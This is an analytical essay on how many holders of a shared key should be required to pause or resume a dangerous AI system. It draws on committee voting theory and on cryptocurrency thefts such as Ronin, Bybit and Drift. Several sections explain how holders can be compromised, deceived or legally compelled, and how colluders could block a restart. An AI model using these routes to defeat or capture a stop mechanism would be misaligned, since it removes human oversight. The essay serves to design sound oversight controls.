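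Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the best rule for a committee of fixed size in a more general setting. Koh (2005), in *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, gives a version for equally skilled members who vote independently. If a is the chance that a holder votes to halt in a real danger, b the chance in a false alarm, π the prior chance of danger and r the ratio of the two costs, the number of votes must exceed:

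[n × ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − π)/π) − ln r] ÷ [ln(a/b) + ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))]

For the seven holders, this comes to 2.3, 3.6 and 4.2 at the three cost ratios, which round up to three, four and five again.

Koh mainly studies a committee that consults its members one at a time, with a cost for each opinion. After each vote, the committee should accept the project, reject it or ask someone else, depending on how many members have approved so far. The range of approval counts that justifies asking someone else narrows as more people vote. If delay is harmful, the first few members should vote at the same time, because no decision is possible until they have all voted. In the example where a wrong halt and a missed halt are equally bad, two unanimous votes don't justify a halt but three do, so the group has to consult at least three holders before it can order one.

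Koh also finds that requiring approval from everyone, or from just one person, is best only under very narrow conditions. For the seven holders, unanimity would be best only if a false halt were more than 588 times as bad as a missed one. Letting any single holder order a halt would be best only if a missed halt were more than about 100,000 times as bad as a false one.

When holders differ in skill, a plain count of signatures wastes information. For example, an expert might vote to halt in 95% of real dangers and 5% of false alarms, and a generalist in 60% and 30%. Changing the expert's vote from "no" to "yes" multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 361, while changing the generalist's multiplies them by only 3.5. Because these effects multiply, each holder's voting weight should be proportional to the logarithm of their number, which gives the expert nearly five times the generalist's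 weight. A group could do this by giving the expert five shares of the key, but an attacker could then get five signatures by corrupting one person, so the best weighting for combining judgements can make the key less secure.

Unanimity has another weakness when holders reason about each other's votes. Under a seven-of-seven rule, a holder's vote matters only if the other six have all voted to halt. In that case, danger is 588 times as likely as a false alarm even after she counts her own evidence against it, so she should vote to halt whatever her evidence is. If all seven reason like this, their votes no longer reflect what they know, and a rule that looks extremely cautious can produce needless halts. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this argument about unanimous juries in the American Political Science Review in 1998. Sah and Stiglitz consider strategic voting, but not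 votes that ignore a member's own evidence.

### The unilateralist's curse

Many machines have a stop button that anyone can press, and the escalator in Massachusetts would have been safer if more people had felt free to press its button. The argument against extending this to large systems holds even if everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, because it takes only one person who overestimates the benefits.

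One holder alone would halt the system in 10% of false alarms. If any of the seven can halt it, the chance that at least one does so in a false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. About 5,200 of the 9,900 false alarms would then end in a halt, though each holder is as careful as before. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner has often paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

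Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should defer more to the group. A k-of-n threshold enforces something like it, since a holder who is alone in wanting a halt can't order one. Requiring all seven holders to agree guards against one person's rashness, but it also lets one holder who underestimates the danger block the halt. If each holder independently recognizes a real danger 80% of the time, the group acts in only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of real dangers.

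People disagree about whether lone action does more harm than good in practice. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, argues that it has mostly been beneficial and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The dispute matters less for stop orders than for irreversible steps such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If a halt lasts ten minutes and does little damage, halting on half of all false alarms may be tolerable in order to miss almost no real ones. That would be too many false halts if each were as long and sweeping as the one in June 2026. How many people should have to agree to a halt therefore depends partly on who may lift it and how quickly.

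### What the arithmetic assumes

The inputs are guesses, and some results are more sensitive to them than others. If a holder's chance of being compromised is 10% instead of 5%, the risk of capture rises from 0.38% to 2.6% at three of seven, and from 0.019% to 0.27% at four of seven. Doubling the chance that a holder is unreachable, from 20% to 40%, raises the risk of paralysis at four of seven from 3.3% to 29%. A group can estimate how often holders are unreachable by calling them without warning at three in the morning. It has no comparable test for compromise, because a compromised holder will try to look honest.

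In the model, every holder also has the same goal and the same costs. Sah and Stiglitz explicitly assume that committee members want the same thing and differ only in what they have seen. The holders of a stop key could include a regulator who gets blamed for a disaster and a company that loses money during every halt. Their votes would then reflect their interests as well as the evidence, and a company's vote against halting would be weaker evidence about the danger than the same vote from a regulator.

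Holders in the model also send only a yes or no. Real holders would talk to each other, which could help a great deal if one had seen something the others had missed, but could also spread a mistake.

The most important assumption is that the holders are independent, because the calculations multiply their probabilities together. The assumption fails for the capture figures if one attack can compromise several holders at once, and for the waiting times if an emergency takes down the network they all use. Their judgements may not be independent either. Suppose all seven holders rely on the same report and vote to halt if it indicates danger. If the report is as reliable as one holder, their seven votes provide no more evidence than one. The odds of danger rise from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7%. Seven independent votes would make danger about 21,000 times as likely as a false alarm.

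## When the holders are not independent

Holders are independent if an attack, outage or mistake that affects one doesn't make the same problem more likely for the others. The last section's figures are for independent holders, but real holders usually have something in common, such as an employer, a brand of phone or a government.

Suppose that one event with a 1% chance per year, such as a serious flaw in software they all use, would give an attacker every share at once. The yearly risk is then:

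chance of capture = 1% + 99% × chance of capture by separate attacks

At three of seven, this raises the risk of capture from 0.38% to 1.37%, and at four of seven from 0.019% to 1.02%. Even at seven of seven, the risk is 1%. Requiring a fifth signature, which made capture 32 times less likely when the holders were independent, now lowers the risk only from 1.02% to 1.00%. It still increases the likelihood of paralysis by as much as before.

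Often only some of the holders share a weakness, and a group can limit how many do. Since any k of the n holders can issue an order and any n − k + 1 can block one, no single employer, supplier or government should have power over more than k − 1 holders, or over more than n − k. With seven holders, both limits are three if the threshold is four, and the stricter limit is two if the threshold is three or five.

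| What holders may share | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Employer | Could one manager order them to sign, or forbid it? |
| Devices and software | Could one supplier's update change what they see or sign? |
| Account recovery | Could one help desk or administrator reset their access and take it over? |
| Source of information | Could one false report mislead them? |
| Legal jurisdiction | Could one country's courts or police compel them? |

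A list of the holders' names and organisations mostly answers the first and last questions. The other three need more investigation, because seven holders from seven organisations may all use the same login service without knowing it.

### Tracing who controls an action

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, propose a method for finding such hidden connections. The analyst picks one action, such as releasing a payment, and lists every way it could happen, including software updates, password recovery and emergency overrides as well as the normal procedure. The analyst then notes who controls each step and treats everything under common control as a single "trust domain". The result is a list of the smallest groups of domains that can make the action happen, whether or not the rules allow it.

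One example is a company that releases a payment when two of three managers approve it. If the managers control their own logins and a separate department releases the money, an attacker has to compromise two managers and that department. But if one identity service can restore access to all three accounts, whoever runs the service can supply both approvals, and the software will still count two approvers.

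In another example, a signing device needs one party to send a command and another to accept it, but an administrator who can install maintenance software can make the device sign without either of them. The two parties together are one sufficient group, and the administrator alone is another.

Wu and colleagues also apply the method to a signing system from Havenlon, the company they work for. The normal route to a signature needs five domains, but the computer that submits requests can replace the certificates that the system uses to recognise two of the others, so another route needs only three. That computer still can't produce a signature alone.

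The method doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. Two careful domains may be safer than five careless ones, so the size of the smallest group doesn't measure safety. The analyst can also miss a recovery route, which would make the arrangement look safer than it is. The method also can't establish that separate domains won't collude or fail because of the same bug. The payment and signing-device examples are constructed, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The Havenlon source material isn't public, and the paper claims no independent reproduction. But the main point, that common control can defeat a count of approvers, doesn't depend on Havenlon, because a theft in 2022 had already demonstrated it.

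### Ronin: five keys through one company

The Ronin bridge let players of the game Axie Infinity move cryptocurrency between two blockchains, which are shared ledgers that record who owns what. A withdrawal needed approval from any five of nine computers called validators. On 23 March 2022 an attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attacker had compromised one employee of Sky Mavis, the company behind the game.

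Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's token owners. Halborn, a security firm, explains that in November 2021 Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help with a heavy load of free transactions. The arrangement ended a month later, but nobody withdrew the permission.

Sky Mavis held four keys, the most that one company should have had under a five-of-nine rule. Suppose, as before, that each organisation has a 5% chance per year of being compromised by an attacker. The annual risk of capture would be 0.003% with nine independent validators, but it is 1.1% with four keys at one company and the rest at five others. The leftover permission gave Sky Mavis a fifth signature, which raised the risk to 5%, the same as if it had held the only key. By the method of Wu and colleagues, the smallest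 sufficient group was Sky Mavis alone.

The theft went unnoticed for six days. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, it was discovered when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The company later admitted that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight of nine and planning to add validators (Fortune, 2022). Adding validators at other organisations addresses the cause, while raising the threshold does so only by requiring almost everyone to agree. If each validator were unreachable 20% of the time, as in the last section's example, an eight-of-nine rule would fail in 56% of emergencies. That failure rate is tolerable for a bridge, because its customers merely wait for their money, but it would make a stop key close to useless.

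### Signers who approved the wrong thing

In 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The wallet required several signatures, but the attackers didn't have to steal the signers' keys. According to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the signers believed they were approving a routine internal transfer, but the message they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

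The signers' shared weakness was a web interface from a company called Safe, which the attackers had altered after breaking into a Safe developer's computer. The altered interface worked normally for everyone else. CTech reports that Sygnia, the firm that investigated, found no breach of Bybit's own systems.

Each signer also had a separate hardware device that might have revealed the difference, but they approved without checking the full details on it, according to an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the rival exchange Binance, publicly asked how this check could have failed for several people at once. The signers probably all trusted the same screen, so the later approvals added little protection beyond the first.

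On 1 April 2026, attackers used deception to capture a group much more like a holder of halt authority. Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had given administrative powers to a five-member Security Council, any two of whom could act together. BlockSec (2026), another security firm, found that the attackers had persuaded two members to sign transactions in advance, through phishing or misleading requests. These approvals would normally have lapsed quickly, but the attackers used a Solana feature that keeps them valid indefinitely. They waited, then used the approvals to take over the council's powers and steal about $285 million. Industry experts suspected North Korea, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026).

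Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* attributes the exploit to the low threshold and the lack of further safeguards. If each member independently had a 5% risk of being compromised, raising the threshold from two of five to three of five would lower the risk of capture from 2.3% to 0.12%. The gain is probably smaller against deception, since a request that looks genuine to two members may well look genuine to a third.

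A time limit inside the signed message would have been more useful. If a machine rejects any stop order more than two hours old, an attacker can't save up signatures over several weeks. An honest group would almost never need more than two hours to collect its signatures, even with a five-of-seven threshold and the last section's reply times.

### How deception differs from theft

A thief has to steal k secrets, each from a different holder. Someone who deceives the holders may need only one lie if they all rely on the same screen or report. Replacing the keys afterwards makes the stolen secrets useless, but it doesn't stop someone who can repeat the lie to the holders of the new keys.

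Holders who are tricked into signing, unlike those whose keys are stolen, have a chance to notice the fraud. Suppose an attacker sends a false order to seven holders, four of whom must sign, and each independently has a 50% chance of spotting the fraud. If those who spot it only decline to sign, the order still gets four signatures half the time. If a single warning leads all the others to check again and catch the fraud, it succeeds only when nobody notices at first, which happens in 1 of 128 attempts on average. Holders therefore need a way to warn each other that doesn't depend on the system that delivered the request. The warning shouldn't count as a formal veto, or one bad holder could block every genuine stop.

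Automated signers do not reconsider a request that passes their checks. The Liquid Network issues tokens that represent bitcoin, and a federation of its members guards the bitcoin with an 11-of-15 signing rule. On 6 September 2026, an attacker withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin, worth some $320 million, with 11 valid signatures, in exchange for tokens that should never have existed. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network* reports that the service that processed the withdrawal blamed a bug in Elements, the software that Liquid uses to check such requests. Protos could not establish which bug the attacker used. The attacker did not need the federation's emergency keys, which worked only after a wait of about 56 days.

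Mempool.space, a federation member running different software, rejected the block of transactions containing the withdrawal, while Blockstream, which maintains most of Elements, accepted it. If enough of the 15 signers had used software that rejected the block, they would have refused the withdrawal. But disagreement alone doesn't show which software is right. When the two companies' figures diverged in January, Adam Back of Blockstream blamed outdated software at Mempool.space.

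An even larger theft followed on 29 October 2026, when Binance lost an estimated $6.3 billion. The exchange found no evidence of a leaked key. According to its initial account, relayed in Live Trading News' *Binance*, an attacker may have used an engineer's laptop to reach an internal system and submit unauthorised withdrawals. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, found that Binance wallets on nine networks had produced valid signatures for the attacker within about half an hour, using several types of key and signing scheme. TRM thinks the attacker could probably make Binance's system sign transactions the attacker chose. If these early findings are correct, splitting each key into shares would not have helped unless the devices holding the shares had checked the requests independently.

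### Ukraine's request to ICANN

Pressure can also sway holders who understand exactly what they are signing. ICANN, which holds the DNS root key, faced this kind of pressure at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when it received a request concerning its wider powers over internet names, not the key.

On 28 February 2022 ICANN received a letter from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister. In the letter, reproduced in OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022), Fedorov asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru and .su, permanently or temporarily. He also asked it to help revoke the security certificates of websites under those domains and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued that Russian propaganda sites had made the atrocities in Ukraine possible and that cutting them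 off would help people find reliable information. He planned to ask RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and neighbouring regions, to withdraw its Russian members' internet addresses.

Marby (2022), then ICANN's chief executive, refused two days later, citing limits on what ICANN could do among other reasons. Other organisations issue the certificates, so ICANN could not revoke them. He also wrote that independent operators maintain the root servers, although ICANN itself runs the one whose address appears in Fedorov's letter.

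His other reasons were about what ICANN should do. He wrote that it existed to keep the internet working, "not for its coordination role to be used to stop it from working". For national domains, its job is mainly to validate requests from authorised parties in the country concerned, and no agreed policy lets it disconnect a domain on its own initiative. He argued that acting at one country's request against another would do lasting damage to trust in the system. He also said that people need broad access to the internet to get reliable information.

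Andrew Sullivan, head of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, supported ICANN's refusal. In Tech Newsday's *ICANN Reject Ukraine’s Plea To Revoke Russia’s Top Level Domains* (2022), he says that cutting Russia off would be a slippery slope towards a divided internet. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* suggests that Ukraine may have misunderstood how much power ICANN had.

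Critics thought ICANN was failing to help in an emergency. Teelucksingh (2022), in *UA asking ICANN to introduce sanctions targeting Russian Federation's access*, quotes Oksana Prykhodko, who wrote from Kyiv under bombardment that Ukraine's digital infrastructure had received no real support from ICANN or RIPE NCC. Murphy (2022) reports that 36 internet policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, backed a narrower measure than removing .ru, a list of sanctioned domains and addresses that networks could block. The list could target particular sites, whereas removing .ru would have cut off schools and hospitals along with the propaganda.

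ICANN did use a smaller power on 7 March, when it let the companies that sell domain names give customers affected by the war more time to renew, according to Botterman (2022), the chair of its board.

The holders of a stop key couldn't use Marby's best argument, because stopping things would be their job. They would need a written mandate that says which systems they may stop and for what kinds of danger, so that they could turn down a request outside it without judging the politics. But a narrow mandate may not cover the next emergency if nobody foresaw it.

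### Courts in the holders' own country

Ukraine could only ask ICANN to act, because ICANN is a Californian non-profit outside Ukraine's jurisdiction. A holder's own government can threaten fines or prison. Anthropic considered the June 2026 order mistaken but still withdrew both models the same day. Holders can challenge an order, but they usually have to obey it during the case unless a judge suspends it. Few groups could count on several members accepting jail to protect a key.

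The arrangement is safer if the holders a court can reach are too few to do what it demands. Under a four-of-seven rule, a court that can reach only three holders can't obtain four signatures, even if all three are willing to comply. It also can't block an order that the other four want to sign. The group therefore needs holders in at least three countries, with no more than three in any one country.

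The location of the shares matters as much as the holders' nationality. The crypto officers for the DNS root come from several countries, but their credentials stay at ICANN's two sites in the United States. In principle, a US court that took control of a site could have the deposit boxes opened without any foreign officer's help. The officers would probably know and could tell the world, but they couldn't prevent it. Shares that holders keep at home in different countries give better protection, although a court may still have power over a citizen who lives abroad or a foreign company with local offices.

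A government that controls the data centre can order the company to shut the system down without the key, as the Commerce Department did, or to ignore a stop order from abroad. Spreading the holders across countries mainly keeps one government from using the key against machines in another country.

A judge who orders the holders to stop a system that is endangering the public may be providing the check that the group was meant to have, rather than attempting capture. Spreading the holders across jurisdictions protects them from that judge as much as from a corrupt one.

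### What the remedies cost in time

Of the remedies, separate devices add the least delay in an emergency. A stop order can be short enough to read in full, so each holder could check it on a second device from another manufacturer. If this takes everyone five extra minutes, the average wait for four of seven signatures rises from 23 to 28 minutes. Preparation takes more work. The group needs at least three programs to ensure that no more than three holders use the same one, and somebody has to test that all the programs interpret an order the same way, because a bug could otherwise block a genuine stop.

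A second device can confirm what the order says, but the holders need independent evidence to judge whether the AI system is dangerous. In the last section's example, one report of danger, as reliable as one holder, raised the probability of a real emergency from 1% to about 7%. Two independent reports that agree raise it to 39%, and three raise it to 84%. The group could therefore get most of the benefit by dividing the holders among three sources instead of running seven investigations. If examining a source doubles each holder's response time, four signatures take about 46 minutes instead of 23. Sources that monitor the system continuously would shorten this delay.

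Spreading the holders across jurisdictions can make the group slower or faster, depending on the hour. If three of the seven are asleep on the other side of the world, all four who are awake have to sign, which takes just over an hour on average. But if all seven live in one city, an alarm at three in the morning may get no answer. Paying one person at each organisation to stay on call solves both problems.

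Rotation is done between emergencies, so it doesn't take time during one. Suppose that attackers who compromise a holder stay hidden. After five years without changes, each holder has a 23% chance of being under someone else's control, and there is a 5.1% chance that at least four of the seven are. If the group brings in new holders and clean devices and refreshes the shares every year, the chance of four or more being compromised at once during those five years falls to about 0.1%. A yearly review might also have caught Axie DAO's forgotten permission. However, new holders know the procedure less well and will probably respond more slowly until they have practiced.

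Publishing a log of each order after it takes effect adds no delay, but it can only expose a false order, not prevent it. Even that would have helped Ronin, where the theft went unnoticed for six days. Wu and colleagues point out that control over an action is separate from control over its official record, and one group may have both, so the log has to be outside the holders' control. Publishing each order before it takes effect would give outsiders a chance to object to a false one, but it would also warn anyone who wanted to keep the system running.

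## Different thresholds for pausing and resuming

A group that shares a stop key can set one threshold for stopping a system and another for starting it again. A common proposal is to let a few holders pause, for example three of seven, and require many to resume, for example five of seven. At the reply times assumed earlier, three signatures arrive after 15 minutes on average and five after 33. The group would therefore stop a dangerous system sooner without making it easier to restart.

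### Why pausing might need fewer signatures

The argument has three premises: a short pause does little harm, a delay in pausing is harmful, and resuming can wait. Lido, a service that pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum blockchain, relies on the first. *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle*, a proposal to the token holders who govern Lido, argues that a false alarm would do limited damage because it would stop only withdrawals, and only temporarily.

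In the earlier model of honest mistakes, switching one vote changed the odds of danger 36-fold. A pause must therefore be at least 36 times less harmful than a full halt to justify requiring one fewer signature. Ten minutes is about 2,600 times shorter than the eighteen-day stop of June 2026. If harm were proportional to duration, a ten-minute pause would justify requiring three signatures instead of five.

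Some stops, however, cause damage immediately. If an AI agent is stopped after moving a client's money into a holding account but before sending it to a supplier, the client no longer has the money and the supplier hasn't been paid. If the agent then restarts without a record of the first step, it may take the money again. Database programmers avoid this problem by grouping steps so that either all of them happen or none do. A stop order could similarly make the agent undo an unfinished payment and refuse new ones. Letting the agent finish the payment would be riskier, because that payment might be the reason for the stop.

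The second premise holds well for payments, since money sent to a thief is hard to get back. The third depends on the payment, because a supplier can usually wait a day, but staff expecting their wages may not be able to.

All three premises are doubtful if the agent controls the cooling of a chemical reactor. Cutting it off with a valve in the wrong position could overheat the reactor within minutes, so even a short pause is harmful and resuming can't wait. Delay does harm if the agent is mishandling the valve, but a mistaken stop does too. The stop order would have to transfer control to a simpler automatic system or a trained operator. Without such a fallback, a false stop could be as harmful as a missed one, and the best threshold in the earlier example would go back up to five.

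### How three colluders can block a restart

A high threshold for resuming can also let a minority of holders keep the system off. If pausing takes three of seven signatures and resuming takes five, attackers who control three holders can pause the system for as long as they like, because the other four are one signature short of restarting it. If resuming took only four signatures, the honest holders could undo the pause themselves.

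In general, suppose that h of n holders can pause and r must agree to resume. After a captured group of h pauses the system, n − h holders remain, and they can resume without the captured group only if:

r ≤ n − h

Meeting this condition also lets the four holders who didn't sign cancel a justified pause. If resuming instead took five signatures (r = 5), at least one would have to come from the three who ordered the pause. Three honest holders could then keep a dangerous system off even if its owner had won over the other four. But three colluders could block a resumption in the same way, because a mechanism that only counts signatures can't distinguish them from honest holders.

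To make a wrongful pause last, attackers must control enough holders both to order it and to block its removal, which is the larger of h and n − r + 1. The table assumes, as before, that each holder independently has a 5% chance per year of being compromised.

| To pause | To resume | Wrongful pause possible | Wrongful pause that the others can't lift | Wrongful resumption possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
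| 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4.4% | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4.4% | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.0006% |

Lowering the pause threshold from three to two makes wrongful pauses about 12 times as likely, but doesn't make lasting ones more likely. A group that wants faster pauses can therefore lower the threshold if it accepts more brief wrongful pauses and doesn't set the threshold for resuming too high.

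The table also assumes that every honest holder can eventually sign. With three colluders and r = 4, the other four all need working shares. If each has the earlier 3% chance per year of losing its share without noticing, and nobody checks for five years, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the four can't sign. Even if the four restart the system, the colluders can immediately pause it again.

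### Pauses that expire

If a pause ends by itself, colluders can't prolong it by refusing to sign. Lido's GateSeal, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, creates this kind of pause. According to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*, any three members of a six-member committee could use it to stop withdrawals for 11 days. Withdrawals would then resume unless Lido's token holders voted to extend the pause.

Lido based the length of the pause on how fast its token holders can decide. *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* gives the formula as twice the length of a vote plus one day, which came to 11 days because Lido had just lengthened its votes to five days. The original proposal, *Lido V2 GateSeal Committee*, had allowed only six days.

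Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, needs even fewer signatures to pause. The Optimism Foundation can stop withdrawals with one signature, but only the network's Security Council can lift or renew the pause. Under Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*, the pause expires after three months, or after six if the Foundation first pauses one part of the system and then pauses everything shortly before the first pause ends. After that, nobody can pause again until the council resets the mechanism. The council can also remove the Foundation from the role at any time. Barring software bugs, blocking withdrawals permanently would take 75% of the council.

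The Foundation can thus pause the system within minutes but can't keep it paused indefinitely. However, a mistaken pause could last three months if the council is slow to correct it. Optimism's *Superchain withdrawal pause test* (2025) records a successful drill of the procedure on its test network in April 2025 and announces one on the live network for 14 May.

The drawback of expiry is that a dangerous system comes back on, still unfixed, if the wider group can't agree in time. Lido faced a version of this problem because its depositors can block decisions by its token holders. *Tiebreaker committee*, a note on Lido's committees, explains that if depositors are blocking decisions, the pause lasts until decisions can take effect again. That solves the problem, but a captured committee could get a much longer pause if a dispute with depositors were under way.

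### Pause powers that work once

The GateSeal committee could use its power only once, after which Lido's token holders had to appoint a committee again. Three colluders could therefore cause only one 11-day pause. But a false alarm could use up the committee's one pause just before a real emergency. An attacker could even provoke a false alarm, then strike once withdrawals resumed.

Each GateSeal also expired within a year, even if unused, and Lido had to install, check and vote on a new one. *CircuitBreaker*, a 2026 proposal, would replace the seals with a permanent program. According to Lido's documentation, a committee that pauses one part of the service loses its power over that part only. The program also checks that the pause has taken effect.

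Committees keep their power under CircuitBreaker by regularly sending a signal called a heartbeat. A committee that has lost too many keys can't send one, so its power lapses before an emergency reveals the loss. Heartbeats therefore serve much the same purpose as the drills suggested earlier for a stop key. But a captured committee can send heartbeats too, and it no longer needs a yearly vote to stay in place. A heartbeat also doesn't prove that a pause would work, because when Lido registers a committee, CircuitBreaker doesn't check that it has permission to pause the program in question.

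A stop key could use a narrower version of the single-use rule, in which only the holders who sign a pause lose the right to sign another. With seven holders and a pause threshold of three, the remaining four could still order one more pause. Three colluders could therefore order only one pause, and the honest holders could still order another after a false alarm. The second pause would be less reliable than the first, though. If each holder is unreachable 20% of the time, the last four would fail to produce three signatures in 18% of emergencies.

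A pause power that lapses on a fixed date can also lapse too soon. Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service, set a deadline for each of its pools after which staff could no longer pause it, so that users could trust them not to interfere forever. When an attacker exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team could pause newer pools but not older ones whose deadlines had passed. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) recommend ending such a power when there is proof of safety, such as a long period without critical bugs, instead of on a set date.

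### Cooling-off periods and a wider body

Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, relies more on delays and elections. Any action by its 12-member Security Council needs nine members' signatures. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* lets the council act immediately in a security emergency, but it must later publish a report justifying the action. Outside emergencies, its decisions go through waiting periods of eight and three days, with a further technical delay between them. Users who object can withdraw their money in the meantime.

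A group with a stop key could use a cooling-off period in two places. A one-day delay between the vote to resume and the restart would give the outvoted holders time to produce new evidence. This would do little harm where resuming can wait, but it would be unsuitable for the reactor. A ban on a second pause by the same holders within a week would stop colluders from pausing the system each time the others restarted it. If the ban had an exception for new evidence, someone outside the group would have to judge the evidence, because colluders could always claim to have some.

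Arbitrum's council wouldn't meet the r ≤ n − h condition on its own. If nine of its twelve members stop something, only three are left, and undoing it also takes nine signatures. Token holders provide the safeguard by replacing half the council each year. They can also remove a member early if holders of at least 10% of the voting tokens take part and five-sixths of the votes favour removal. Nine council members can also remove a member. The constitution advises against electing more than three people connected to one organisation, since four could veto any decision.

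The wider body's rules also create vetoes, since anyone with more than a sixth of the votes cast can protect a captured member from removal by the token holders. The token holders can abolish the council's emergency powers by ordinary majority, if enough of them vote, but the full procedure takes at least 42 days. The software that carries out their decisions can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *Offchain Security Council Rotation Update* (2025), a security review, found that malicious members could temporarily avoid removal if an election had just ended and the new members were waiting to take their seats. The reviewers rated the problem low-severity and difficult to exploit.

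The key holders must also not be able to block the wider body from acting against them. At ENS, a naming service for Ethereum, any four of the Security Council's eight members can cancel a harmful decision by the token holders. ENS acknowledges that attackers who controlled the whole council could also cancel a decision to abolish it, so it set a two-year limit, after which anyone can take away the council's power.

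### MakerDAO's shutdown with no way back

MakerDAO, which issued a digital currency pegged to the dollar, had an Emergency Shutdown Module that would have closed the system and returned the assets backing the currency to users. Elem and Talmon classify it as a power of the whole community, not of a small committee. The system could not have resumed afterward, so a wrongful shutdown would have been permanent whatever the threshold.

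MakerDAO, now called Sky, has since abandoned the module. Elem and Talmon attribute this to the risk of someone triggering it maliciously and the huge effort of unwinding everybody's positions. They also found no major blockchain service that had carried out a full shutdown by community vote during a crisis. MakerDAO did use a narrower power in March 2023, when its token holders voted to adjust one part of the system after another dollar-pegged currency lost its value. A stop that can't be reversed may need such a high threshold that it is no use in an emergency.

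### How quickly emergency powers have worked

Elem and Talmon collected 705 losses and attacks from 2016 to 2026 and verified the details of 52 cases in which someone used an emergency power. They measure response time from when somebody raises a credible alert, so they exclude delays in detection, such as the six days the Ronin attack went unnoticed.

| Who could act | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average containment success |
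|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of key-holders, sometimes only one | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council or committee with a limited mandate | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| The whole community, by vote or general agreement | 5 | days to weeks | 88% |

These times support a low pause threshold. They also suggest that the earlier estimate of 23 minutes to collect four of seven signatures is optimistic, because real councils have to work out what is happening and prepare the order before they sign it.

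The success rates are much weaker evidence. In several of the community's five cases, a smaller group had already frozen the money and the vote only decided what to do with it. In May 2025, for example, thieves took $220 million from Cetus, a trading service on the Sui blockchain. The operators of Sui's computers quickly froze $162 million by refusing to process the thieves' transactions, and a vote with 90.9% support later authorised its recovery. This was a fast stop followed by a slow, widely supported release, so it provides little evidence of how well a community could stop a theft in progress.

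The 52 cases also can't show how often emergency powers go unused. Elem and Talmon count 601 attacks in which someone could in theory have intervened, but only 130 in which anyone did. Their totals don't separate services that had no pause power from those whose holders failed to use it, so they don't show this either.

The Binance theft of October 2026 shows how much a quick stop can save. Most of the money left within about 20 minutes. Tether and Circle, which issue dollar-pegged currencies, can each block any wallet that holds their currency. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing TRM Labs, reports that Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Tether claims it acted within 30 minutes and froze more than $1.5 billion, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026).

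Even this was too slow to stop much of the money. TRM explains in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* that the thieves raced to sell Tether's currency or borrow ether against it before the freeze. They still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer that could freeze the coins.

Other stops came too late to protect the original target. In May 2025 the team behind Cork Protocol, a financial service on Ethereum, paused its remaining markets about an hour after an alert, but the attacker had already emptied the targeted market. According to CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*, thieves stole about $292 million from a service called KelpDAO on 18 April 2026, and Arbitrum's council froze $71 million of it late on 20 April. The council could do so only because the thieves had left that money on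 Arbitrum for two days.

### Disputed freezes

In *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council explains that it froze the KelpDAO money by briefly changing Arbitrum's software so it could send a transaction in the thief's name, moving 30,766 ether to an address nobody could use, and then restoring the original software. Most replies on Arbitrum's forum supported the decision, but several people objected that the council had no published criteria for using this power and that the same technique could move anyone's money. They also asked for a full timeline and an explanation of the authorities' role.

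The law firm Travers Smith calls the freeze "surprising and perhaps controversial" in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. The council used its power again after the Binance theft, and Brooks (2026) describes renewed questions about how much control the council has in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*. Releasing that money has been far slower than freezing it. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the token holders' vote had reached its minimum turnout by early December, about five weeks after the freeze.

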